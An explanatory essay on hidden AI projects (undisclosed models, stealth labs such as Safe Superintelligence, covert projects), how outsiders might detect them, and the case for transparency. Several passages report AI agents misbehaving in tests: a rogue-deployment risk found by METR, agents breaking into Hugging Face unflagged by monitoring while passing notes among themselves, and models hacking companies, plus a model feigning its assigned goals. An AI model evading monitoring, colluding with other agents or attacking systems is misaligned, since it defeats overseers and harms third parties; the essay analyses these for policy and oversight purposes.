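# Whether and How to Raise Public Concern about Unknown, Well-Funded AI Projects

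## The question and three kinds of unknown project

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) keep some of their work secret. Most of this secrecy is ordinary business, as when a firm trains a new model and its staff use it for weeks or months before the firm announces it. A few firms publish nothing for years. A company or government could also run an AI project that nobody outside has heard of. All of these are *unknown projects*, meaning AI projects whose existence, aims or current abilities are hidden from outsiders. Since about 2011, people who worry about advanced AI have argued over what an outsider who suspects that such a project is dangerous should do.

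Suppose a software engineer with no connection to a rich technology firm notices over a year that the firm has hired several well-known researchers, bought two robotics companies and ordered far more computing power than its products seem to need. The researchers have stopped publishing. A former colleague who now works there changes the subject at dinner. The firm may be building a better search engine, or something that its own staff will not be able to control. Should the engineer raise this concern in public, and if so, how?

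Real outsiders have raised questions based on similarly slight hints. After Google hired the futurist Ray Kurzweil as a director of engineering, mathbabe's blog post *Singularity Institute and Google* (2013) asked what the company was planning. Another blog post, *Google DeepMind society too must ask more ethical questions* (2014), reviewed Google's recent purchases, including a maker of humanoid robots, and asked whether they added up to a "giant Skynet-like organization". It answered "Probably not", but also doubted that the purchases were unrelated.

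### Why people fear it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do. The usual fear about AGI starts with how hard it is to specify what people want. An AI system pursues whatever goal its code or training gives it, often a numerical score, and no score captures everything its builders care about. A participant in *Google may be trying to take over the world*, a 2014 thread on the forum LessWrong, reported that even parents with no training in computing understood the problem when it was explained this way: the machine would pursue only its score in one narrow task, which is far from all that a person wants out of life. This mismatch is a nuisance in a weak system, but supervisors may have no way to correct a system that is more able than they are. Forum writers of the 2000s and 2010s called a powerful AI whose goals conflict with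 human welfare *unfriendly AI*.

People disagreed from the start about how seriously to take this. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is an edited transcript of a phone call between Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double-digit percentages. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and thought the most likely outcome was that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". In the emails that followed, Karnofsky raised the separate danger that someone might use a very capable and perfectly obedient system to gain control of the world. So a warning that a project is "dangerous" can mean at least two things, that its builders will lose control of the system or that they will use it to seize power, and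 evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which produces better systems that speed up the research further, so that abilities rise very fast. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether a company could go through this without telling anyone, and judges it "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". One commenter doubted the premise, arguing that extra intelligence often brings diminishing returns and that cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do. The post's author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look like a sudden jump from outside, if research accelerates while the company keeps releasing models at its old pace. For example, if a company announces each model two months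 after its staff start using it, outsiders are two months behind at the present pace of research. If research ran ten times as fast, the same delay would leave them behind by twenty months of progress at today's pace.

Secrecy may also make a project more dangerous than the same work done openly. A reply to *Self-improving AGI*, a LessWrong essay from July 2011, gave two reasons. Almost all code has mistakes, and when fewer people read the code, they find fewer of them. A secretive team that learns that a line of research leads to an unfriendly system will also probably not tell other teams doing similar work. Both reasons apply to well-meaning projects as much as to reckless ones.

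### What each kind hides

An *undisclosed model* is a model that a known company has trained and uses internally but has not announced. *Under the Radar* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the Trump administration, says such models are universal in the industry and estimates that the best of them were about two months ahead of the best public models in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that the public hears of a new ability three to nine months after it first exists. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures a gap between models and the second measures how long a given ability stays hidden.

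A *stealth lab* is a company whose existence and funding are public but whose research is not. A *covert project* is one whose backers conceal its existence.

| Kind | What outsiders know | What stays hidden | What a warning asserts | Evidence the warning needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed model | The company, its older models, its general line of work | Current abilities | This model can do something dangerous, or has done it | Outputs, logs, test results, internal papers |
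| Stealth lab | Founders, investors, some contracts | The research | Nobody independent can check this work | Public records, and the absence of publications |
| Covert project | Nothing, or scattered traces | Existence | There is a project, and it is dangerous | Proof that it exists, then proof of what it does |

Someone who warns about an undisclosed model mainly has to show what the model can do, not that it exists, and usually only a person with access can establish that. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* predicts that the public would dismiss an unsupported claim such as "our AI can now design bioweapons", because people have heard so much hype. One commenter thought that a whistleblower (an insider who reports danger to a regulator, the press or the public) would need the model's own research outputs, logs of it doing research by itself, or a large volume of internal correspondence,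 none of which the engineer at the dinner table has.

The engineer has better evidence about a stealth lab, but it supports a smaller claim. Anyone can look up who founded the company, who funded it and whether it has published anything. These facts support a complaint about missing oversight, because the company says it is building something very powerful and no independent person can see how. They do not show that the research is unsafe, so a writer who makes that accusation needs more evidence.

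The engineer must show that a covert project exists before warning about it. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* lists obstacles to hiding a big AI effort: the number of employees who might talk, the computing power and electricity required, and the repeated need to raise money. An outsider might find traces of any of these, but such traces can also have innocent explanations. An engineer who misreads them could raise a false alarm by publicly warning about a project that doesn't exist.

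### Safe Superintelligence, a stealth lab

The clearest example of a stealth lab in the 2020s is Safe Superintelligence, or SSI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI is open about its aim, which it describes on its website as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning AI more able than people. It plans to raise capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them, and says its freedom from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure will let it do so.

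Safe Superintelligence raised money quickly. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists three rounds: $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation, $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion, and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. The total is about $8 billion for a company of roughly 50 people. The Nvidia deal came without a valuation, so the $32 billion figure is still the latest reported.

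Even this public part of the record is less reliable than it looks. NVIDIA (2026) called its investment "substantial" in the announcement of 27 July 2026 but gave no amount. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of "multiple billions of dollars" and puts SSI's total at more than $7 billion. FutureSearch also warns that commercial company profiles contradict one another and that one circulating total, $14.1 billion, is fabricated.

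The companies did say that access to Nvidia's newest systems would raise SSI's computing power about tenfold. Nvidia says it entered the deal after "rare access into the company's closely guarded research". An investor with chips to sell has therefore examined research that no independent reviewer is known to have seen. The public knows little about that research beyond Sutskever's remark, quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, that it concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

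SSI has published almost nothing else. Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), the company's news page, had two entries in December 2025, one on the first $1 billion and one on Gross's departure. As of 25 November 2026, FutureSearch had found no model, product or paper from SSI, and no launch had followed a rumour of one in August. It estimated a 3% chance that SSI would release or announce anything before the end of the year, and a 40% chance that the company would still have shown nothing publicly by the end of 2028.

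The engineer could truthfully say that SSI has billions of dollars, is trying to build superintelligence, and has just arranged for ten times the computing power, and that outsiders cannot judge its safety methods. All of that is on record. The America First Policy Institute also asserts that the US government has no visibility into SSI, because SSI has never released a model. That is an inference, since a private briefing to officials would leave no public trace. None of this shows whether SSI's research is dangerous or safe.

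### Cases that fit badly

The kinds can overlap. SSI may well have trained models that its staff use every day, which would make it both a stealth lab and a holder of undisclosed models. Anyone could warn about SSI's secrecy using the public record, but a warning about one of those models would have to come from someone who had used it.

Companies also sometimes announce a model before releasing it. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released four months later. During those four months, o3 was disclosed but unreleased. Similarly, when a company gives a model only to selected partners, such as organisations that defend computer networks, outsiders know that the model exists and roughly what it is for, but they depend on the company and its partners for any other information.

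A secret team inside a famous firm is harder to classify. The AI Futures Project mentions Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google developed without announcing it. Google was well known, but Dragonfly was a covert project because nothing in Google's known plans would have led an outsider to expect it. By contrast, everyone assumes that a leading AI lab has a next model. The AI Futures Project predicts a mixture of the two for AGI. For some months, only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams in a sealed-off part of the company would know about the latest systems. By the definitions above, this is still an undisclosed model, but for someone gathering evidence it is closer to a covert project, because most employees would have nothing to leak.

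State projects run by contractors raise another difficulty, because reporting a suspicion to the government makes little sense if the government is the customer. Such a project could sit inside a well-known company under a secret contract. Or the programme might be public and the contractor hidden, as with Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone footage, where Google's part came to light only later. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a LessWrong post named after Edward Snowden, who leaked documents on American surveillance, discusses whether a government AGI project would have insiders willing to warn the public.

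### From Google to undisclosed models

The debate began on forums between 2011 and 2014, when people who followed the subject closely disagreed about whether Google, the suspected firm, had an AGI project. In the 2011 call, Tallinn said that Google "actually is working on AGI" and named the developer in charge. In January 2014, Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind set off the LessWrong thread on Google's ambitions, in which one participant recalled a 2012 remark that Google might not even have an AGI team.

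By 2026 nobody disputed that the leading companies had unannounced models. It was unclear how capable those models were, and this mattered more because companies were using them to do AI research. The America First Policy Institute notes that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also notes that Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, with AI writing more than 80% of it. Government policy added to the dispute. In June 2026 the Trump administration set up voluntary government testing of powerful models before their release to partners, and for part of that month it restricted foreign access to two named Anthropic models. The institute objects that neither measure clearly covers a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

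### Three separate questions

People who argue about cases like the engineer's often fail to separate three questions: whether the suspicion is true, whether it is worth voicing, and whom to tell.

Whether to raise a concern depends on more than whether it is true. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* suggests that a company might hide an intelligence explosion because news of it would push rivals to race harder, and an accurate warning from outside could have the same effect. This is an *attention hazard*, the risk that drawing attention to a dangerous possibility leads others to pursue it. A suspicion that is probably false can still be worth passing on if, were it true, the harm would be very great and the listener can easily check it.

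That also raises the question of whom to tell, and the public is only one option. The 2014 LessWrong thread opened with the question of whether anyone had had "a polite word" with Google, which means going to the developer. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to report their undisclosed models to government agencies and does not ask them to tell the public. The engineer could also go to a journalist, or write a post under a real name. How much proof the engineer needs depends on the listener. An official who can demand records needs only a good reason to look, whereas newspaper readers cannot check the claim and would have to take the engineer's word for it.

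## What outsiders can find out about a hidden project

A large AI project has to buy chips, house, power and cool them, hire people who know how to use them, and pay for it all. Each step leaves traces that outsiders can sometimes find. These traces help most when outsiders don't know whether a covert project exists, and least with an undisclosed model, because its owner already had almost everything needed to make it.

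### Chips

The specialised chips that train and run advanced AI come from very few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. Outsiders can therefore estimate how many AI chips exist and try to work out who bought them.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate of 20.2 million chips produced worldwide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could probably trace much of this remainder too, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for.

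That million is only an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, meaning a group of chips that work together, and could be reached only if one owner held every missing chip. The missing chips more likely include many small purchases, warehouse stock, broken units and mistakes in the records. The figure is also a judgement about what further tracing would achieve, and it counts weak and strong chips alike.

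Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is or what it is doing. A catalogue of the largest data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the world's AI chips, or about 3 million. If the engineer's rich firm ran a secret AGI team on its own servers, every chip involved would already be among the 15.7 million with a known owner. A chip count therefore can't expose a covert project inside a famous firm, though it can help to expose one that buys through unknown companies. Chip orders show the scale of a stealth lab's work, as when Nvidia announced its deal with SSI.

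Chip smuggling is a test of how well outsiders can track hidden chips. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, investigators have evidence of less than half of the smuggled capacity, even though governments and journalists were looking for it.

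### Buildings and power

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and turns it all into heat, so its cooling equipment reveals it. The cluster fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual on a satellite image. Smaller clusters use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

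| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but outsiders cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Outsiders cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
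| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | Not realistically detectable from outside | Not realistically detectable from outside |

The evidence for the sharp drop below 10,000 is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten base it on a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to find data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

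Electricity records are a weaker clue. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and so do many cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. A steady load of that size therefore doesn't identify an AI project. A power company is also unlikely to share its records with a curious engineer.

The engineer could, however, read planning permits and buy satellite images. These might reveal a covert project's building or the size of a stealth lab's building, but not what the chips inside were computing.

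### Money, hiring and talk

Customs and ownership records can expose unusual buyers. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. If each chip cost $30,000, that is fewer than 500 chips, a tiny fraction of the number Epoch AI thinks were smuggled. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of this hardware from 2022 to 2025, but C4ADS could say only that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

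Investment rounds are the best financial evidence about a stealth lab, because the lab has to persuade outsiders to invest. They provide no evidence of a covert project that a rich firm funds from its own profits. A listed company publishes its total spending on equipment, but a secret project can be a small part of that total.

Outsiders can often notice whom a firm hires, but they can easily misread what it means. A researcher who joins a firm and stops publishing may be working on AGI, or the firm may just keep all its research confidential. If many specialists in one field join the same stealth lab, outsiders can guess what it is working on. Few people have proposed relying on such evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements and found that six would use satellites, while only two would monitor where AI researchers work.

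Leaks can expose any kind of unknown project, and an insider can describe what a model does, which permits and photographs cannot show. Five of the eight proposals would protect whistleblowers. But smaller projects employ fewer people who might talk, and a commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* pointed out that if rumours of a breakthrough appeared all the time, nobody would believe a true one.

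### How far a covert project could get

Since outsiders can't rule out a covert project, it matters how much one could achieve. The AI Futures Project examines this in detail in AI 2040, a scenario it published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, but each worries that the other has hidden some.

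One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or about 0.25% of the world's 200 million. About half of the world's total goes to AI research, so the project has about 0.5% as much computing power as all other AI research combined.

If one leading company trained a model for three months on all 10 million of its research H100-equivalents, the covert project would need 20 times as long, or five years, to do the same training. It would be less far behind in methods, because it could copy those that other researchers publish or leak. For this reason, the governments in AI 2040 hold back new algorithms and let progress come mainly from extra chips, which can't leak in the same way.

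The assumption of 500,000 chips is reasonable. It is below Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China, though many separate buyers seem to have received those. The worst case is larger. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A project with all of the other 1.5% would be six times as large as the one in this branch. The AI Futures Project calculates that even this larger project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. A commenter on the scenario noted that AI chips probably fail after about five years of use, so a project that could not buy replacements might lose its hardware before then.

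All of this depends on powerful AI continuing to need many chips. If it stops needing them, chip counts and satellite images will become less useful, because the important clusters will be too small to find. Another commenter thought that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case one four-hundredth of the world's chips might be plenty. A reply said that about 90% of progress in algorithms itself depends on large amounts of computing. If that is right, small projects will stay behind.

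Without a treaty, a covert project would have even less chance of building AGI first, because the known companies would be working at full speed with far more chips. Anyone who warns that an unknown firm is about to beat them should be able to explain how it overcame that disadvantage. A project that is far behind could still be dangerous, for example if it used known methods to build weapons.

### A new model in a known data centre

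A company can have an undisclosed model without a secret building or an unexplained purchase. Suppose it has a data centre with 100,000 chips, most of which run last year's model for customers. Its engineers move 30,000 of them to a new model that only the staff can use. The chips draw about as much power as before, the same cooling towers run, and the site looks the same in satellite images.

In principle, an outsider could add up the computing power that customers use and notice that the company has far more than its products need. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* doubts that this would work. The outsider would need to know how much computing power each public model requires and how much the public uses it, and a company that ran its public models more efficiently could free up chips without anyone noticing.

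Most of what outsiders know about undisclosed models comes from the companies themselves. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. Outsiders knew about it months before they could use it, because OpenAI had announced the result.

The testing organisation METR got a much closer look for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make such a deployment very hard to stop. Building permits could not have revealed this. However, the companies took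 part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public hearing of it. They could also remove private information from the report, and METR says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend or that mattered little to its main assessment. A company could have used these terms to conceal something alarming.

### How far ahead internal models are

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo made the AI Futures Project's guess of three to nine months. The America First Policy Institute's figure of two months is for early 2026, and METR's tests allow a rough check on it.

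METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models at about 12 hours and judged that internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. AI Frontiers reported in August 2025 that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that pace, going from 12 hours to 16 takes 7 × log₂(16/12), or about three months.

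The gap is larger if only tasks that a model completes in 80% of attempts are counted. By that measure, public models had time horizons of about 1.5 hours and internal ones 3 to 4 hours, a gap of seven to ten months if time horizons double every seven months. If they double every four months, this gap shrinks to four to six months and the earlier one to under two. METR's uncertainty is also much greater than the difference it reports, since the plausible range for public models was 5 to 61 hours. These figures are consistent with the institute's two months, but also with a considerably longer lead.

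Anthropic's staff began using the first version of the model Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, and the public still could not use it four months later. For part of that time Mythos, like o3 before it, had been announced but not released, so the public knew about the model long before they could use it. The America First Policy Institute mentions reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June, so by then Anthropic may have had a better model that outsiders could not examine.

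The institute expects the gap to widen as companies offer new models to selected partners first. It is reasonable to assume that in 2026 the best internal models were two to four months ahead of those the public could use, and possibly further ahead on work that needs reliability.

### Could a company hide an intelligence explosion?

A lead of a few months would matter far more during an intelligence explosion. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* considers several reasons why a company could not keep one secret.

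Cost is one obstacle to a hidden project, and a serious one for an unknown start-up. The author estimates that a project could cost anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, and uses $10 billion to $100 billion as a working range. Private investors have funded projects of that size before, including the Channel Tunnel, at $21 billion in current money, and a $54 billion gas project in Australia, but they knew what they were buying. SSI is a closer comparison because it has raised about $8 billion without showing the public a product, though even that is below the working range. Cost is a small obstacle for a leading company that already sells AI, because it can keep charging for older models and spend the income on new ones.

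A hidden project could also be exposed because too many people know about it. The author replies that AI systems would do most of the work under a very small team of researchers. The company could monitor everything these systems did, and unlike employees, they could not tell friends about the project after work. A reviewer of the post was sceptical, because companies change slowly and have to consider what their employees want. The reply also assumes that AI can replace most researchers. That had not happened by mid-2026, when the America First Policy Institute complained that thousands of employees could know about a new model before the government did. The secret would be hardest to keep at the beginning, when people still did much of the work.

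Even a real leak might come too late. The company would have built most of its data centres before the intelligence explosion began, so there would be no sudden construction to support the story. If the explosion took only a few months, it might be over while the public was still arguing about whether to believe the leak.

An AI company could fail to keep a project secret from Chinese intelligence and still hide it from the American public. The AI Futures Project points to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Some people conclude that a company or government would gain little from secrecy because foreign spies would probably find out, but this overlooks the value of secrecy from the public.

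Two other conditions would make detection easier. If training the best models required constant interaction with millions of customers, the company would have to release them. The AI Futures Project accepts that this would make secrecy difficult, but expects companies to be able to train AGI without such interaction. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* observed that if only one or two firms were capable of an intelligence explosion, governments would know which ones to watch. This would help officials with the power to demand records much more than it would help the engineer.

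### How likely each kind is

Every leading company almost certainly has undisclosed models, and at least one stealth lab, SSI, definitely exists. Anyone who suspects a company of having either is probably right, but has learned very little about whether it is dangerous.

A large covert project by an unknown private company is very unlikely. Running 100,000 chips would take about a tenth of the chips that may be unaccounted for, roughly $3 billion to buy them at $30,000 each, and 100 megawatts of power obtained without attracting questions. A government could do this more easily, but one commenter on AI 2040 could not think of anyone besides the United States and China who would try. Covert projects with a few hundred chips almost certainly exist, if only because many start-ups work quietly before they launch, but most have nothing to do with AGI.

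The engineer instead suspects a secret project inside a rich, well-known firm, which neither chip counts nor satellite images can rule out. Large firms surely have some AI teams that outsiders have never heard of. A covert AGI project among them is less likely, since several leading companies openly say they are trying to build AGI and would gain little by hiding that aim. They have more reason to hide how much progress they have made.

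The verdict that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible" seems about right for 2026, because so many employees still know about each new model. The risk will grow if companies need fewer people for their research.

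## The argument for speaking publicly

Outsiders depend on AI companies for most of what they know about undisclosed models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, thinks this is dangerous and that the companies should tell the public much more. His April 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, makes an argument with four premises:

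1. When a company builds AGI, its leaders will keep the breakthrough secret for months while they use it to speed up their own research.
2. The few people who know about it will have too little expertise, and too much at stake personally, to judge whether it is safe.
3. Openness would let many more people look for dangers, and would make it harder for a small group to gain power over everyone else.
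4. These gains are worth more than whatever rivals would learn.

Kokotajlo says he is not confident in all this. He used to think the opposite, that openness would cause an intense race and that someone who cut corners on safety would win it.

### Would a company keep AGI secret?

Kokotajlo expects a company's leaders to hide AGI from the public, Congress and most scientists, because they would fear public anger, competitors who would race harder, and enemies who might get the project shut down. He doesn't expect them to hide it from the president, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who had already agreed to help protect it from China would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

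Many AI researchers expect something similar. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Twenty gave a clear answer about what would happen to models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six said it would depend on the company or the government.

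The interviewees' most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a released model would help competitors. Many also said that a company can't use the same chips for customers and for research, and one guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Ten interviewees mentioned the need for money as a reason against secrecy. One of them, a start-up founder, said that AI companies have to raise "another \$20 billion every year", which requires showing investors growing revenue. The sample is small, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

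A company can also be open about a model it chooses not to sell. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", the kind of progress Kokotajlo expected leaders to conceal. Yet the announcement left outsiders unsure what OpenAI had built. FutureSearch (2026) gave only a 43% chance that OpenAI had met a stricter version of the milestone, because it was unclear whether the system counted as autonomous.

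One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay doubted that there would be much to hide, since everyone knows which problems the companies have to solve next. If a company were nine months ahead, outsiders could guess what it was ahead on, but not whether the resulting system was safe, and a press release would not help them much with that. The first premise is therefore doubtful if it means that nobody outside will hear of a breakthrough. But outsiders will probably not learn the details that a safety reviewer would need, and the rest of the argument requires only that.

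### Can a few insiders judge its safety?

Kokotajlo expects a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether the new system is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. That group might have to decide, for example, whether the system is only pretending to have the goals it was given, or whether to retrain it so that its thoughts are easier to read, which would take months and make it less capable. The executives would be judging a product their company's future depended on. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts, because any of them could leak information.

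Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. After some calculation and debate, they correctly concluded that the test was safe, so a small group working in secret can sometimes settle such a question. But they had well-understood physics to rely on, and he argues that nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals an AI system will have after training. He adds that even SpaceX, which knows the laws governing its rockets and simulates each launch in detail, has had test rockets blow up.

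The group may also shrink over time. Chan (2026) notes that a company that automates its AI research needs fewer human researchers, which could leave fewer people in control and reduce society's oversight.

In *'We can't trust them completely'*, a Fortune article from 2 October, Gioino (2026) reported a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI that AI companies often run their most powerful models internally without important safeguards. Chan said these models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and he suspected that the evaluations companies publish before a release do not reflect how they have been using the model.

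OpenAI has acknowledged that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during a test in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

A company can have a good reason to switch some safeguards off. For example, it can't measure how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try. But it should still watch the model, and in these cases the companies also misjudged whether their tests could affect anyone else. The OpenAI agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the attack.

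Kokotajlo's prediction was about AGI. These incidents are evidence that insiders already misjudge weaker systems, but not that outsiders would have done better. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable", and a larger team would have had trouble with the same tools.

### Would openness help?

The idea that openness makes AI safer is older than OpenAI. In 2011, a commenter on *Self-improving AGI* argued that secret teams catch fewer errors and share fewer warnings. The commenter compared AI with cryptography, where experts assume that a system is insecure unless its designers have published it completely. The commenter also imagined three secret teams, each with an insight that, used alone, would produce an AGI that only seems friendly. In this scenario, combining the insights would make an awful result much less likely.

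Another participant replied that the encryption methods people now trust came after programmers had used flawed versions, found the mistakes and fixed them. That might be impossible with AGI if the first flawed version did irreversible damage. Another worry was that careless people would copy a public AGI project and change it. Someone answered that altered copies of open software rarely succeed without marketing and support. That answer is weak for AI, because a dangerous copy could do harm without being popular.

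The objection about first versions is less serious than it was in 2011. Developers now build a series of increasingly capable models, so reviewers could study each one before the next. They could still miss a flaw that appears only in a more capable system.

METR's work on its Frontier Risk Report gives some evidence that a larger group of reviewers notices more. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR evaluator says METR had to justify every question to the companies in advance by connecting it to a specific risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a tiny group at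 METR could see and discuss all of them. When that group could finally talk to more people, those people raised many considerations it had not thought of.

Kokotajlo's 2025 proposal would go much further than METR's arrangement by having a company give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model its staff use. He estimates that this and his other measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for danger. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also favoured some form of transparency, although they disagreed about whether governments should set fixed limits on AI research.

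The third premise is also about power. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AI systems, about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything". Well-meaning leaders might misuse this power. For example, they might fear being put on trial for earlier reckless decisions if they gave it up, and ask their AI systems how to avoid that.

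One commenter on the AI Futures Project essay did not see how openness would prevent this. Whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent system holds the power, and telling more people about the system does not let them choose. If the company told the president, power would pass to the president. If it told everyone, there would still be no reliable way to combine the wishes of billions of people into instructions for the system.

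Kokotajlo concedes part of this, since he expects the same small group to go on making the decisions. But he thinks openness would let a wider range of people influence the discussion and make a secret seizure of power less likely. This seems right as long as courts, legislatures or employees can still stop the leaders, because otherwise the public could only watch.

### What would rivals learn?

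Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what a company discloses. Kokotajlo proposed the first three items below in 2025, including a safety case, which is a document in which a company explains why it thinks a system won't endanger people. The AI Futures Project's 2026 plan for a treaty between the United States and China includes the last item.

| What the company discloses | What outsiders gain | What a rival could learn |
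|---|---|---|
| Test scores of its best internal model | They can see how far ahead it is | That the ability is possible |
| Its safety case | They can look for errors in its reasoning | Some details of training and monitoring |
| Monitored access for ten thousand researchers | They can test the model themselves | The model's outputs, which could help to train a copy |
| Nearly all its research, including code | They can check how it made the model | The methods themselves |

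Another commenter on Kokotajlo's essay raised the most serious objection, that even the 2025 proposals would point competitors towards research that works, help them raise money for it, and let them train their own models on the disclosed model's outputs. Competitors have gained from published research on a large scale before. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recalled that Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic then built their success on it.

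Kokotajlo has two replies. First, he thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so news of a breakthrough would not make them try much harder. That may be true, but they would still make faster progress if they learned which of ten approaches to pursue. Second, he says the Chinese government will find out whether or not the American public does.

### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

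Kokotajlo supports this second reply with the claim that Moscow knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, which is largely true. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating waste in war spending, began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. In 1944 officials told a few congressional leaders about the bomb because they needed money for it, but Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs had been giving the project's secrets to a Soviet courier for more than a year.

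A commenter on the AI Futures Project essay argued that some scientists told Moscow rather than Congress because they did not want any one country to be able to dictate to the rest. Telling Congress would not have prevented that, but telling Moscow might have. People inside an AGI project could reason the same way about China.

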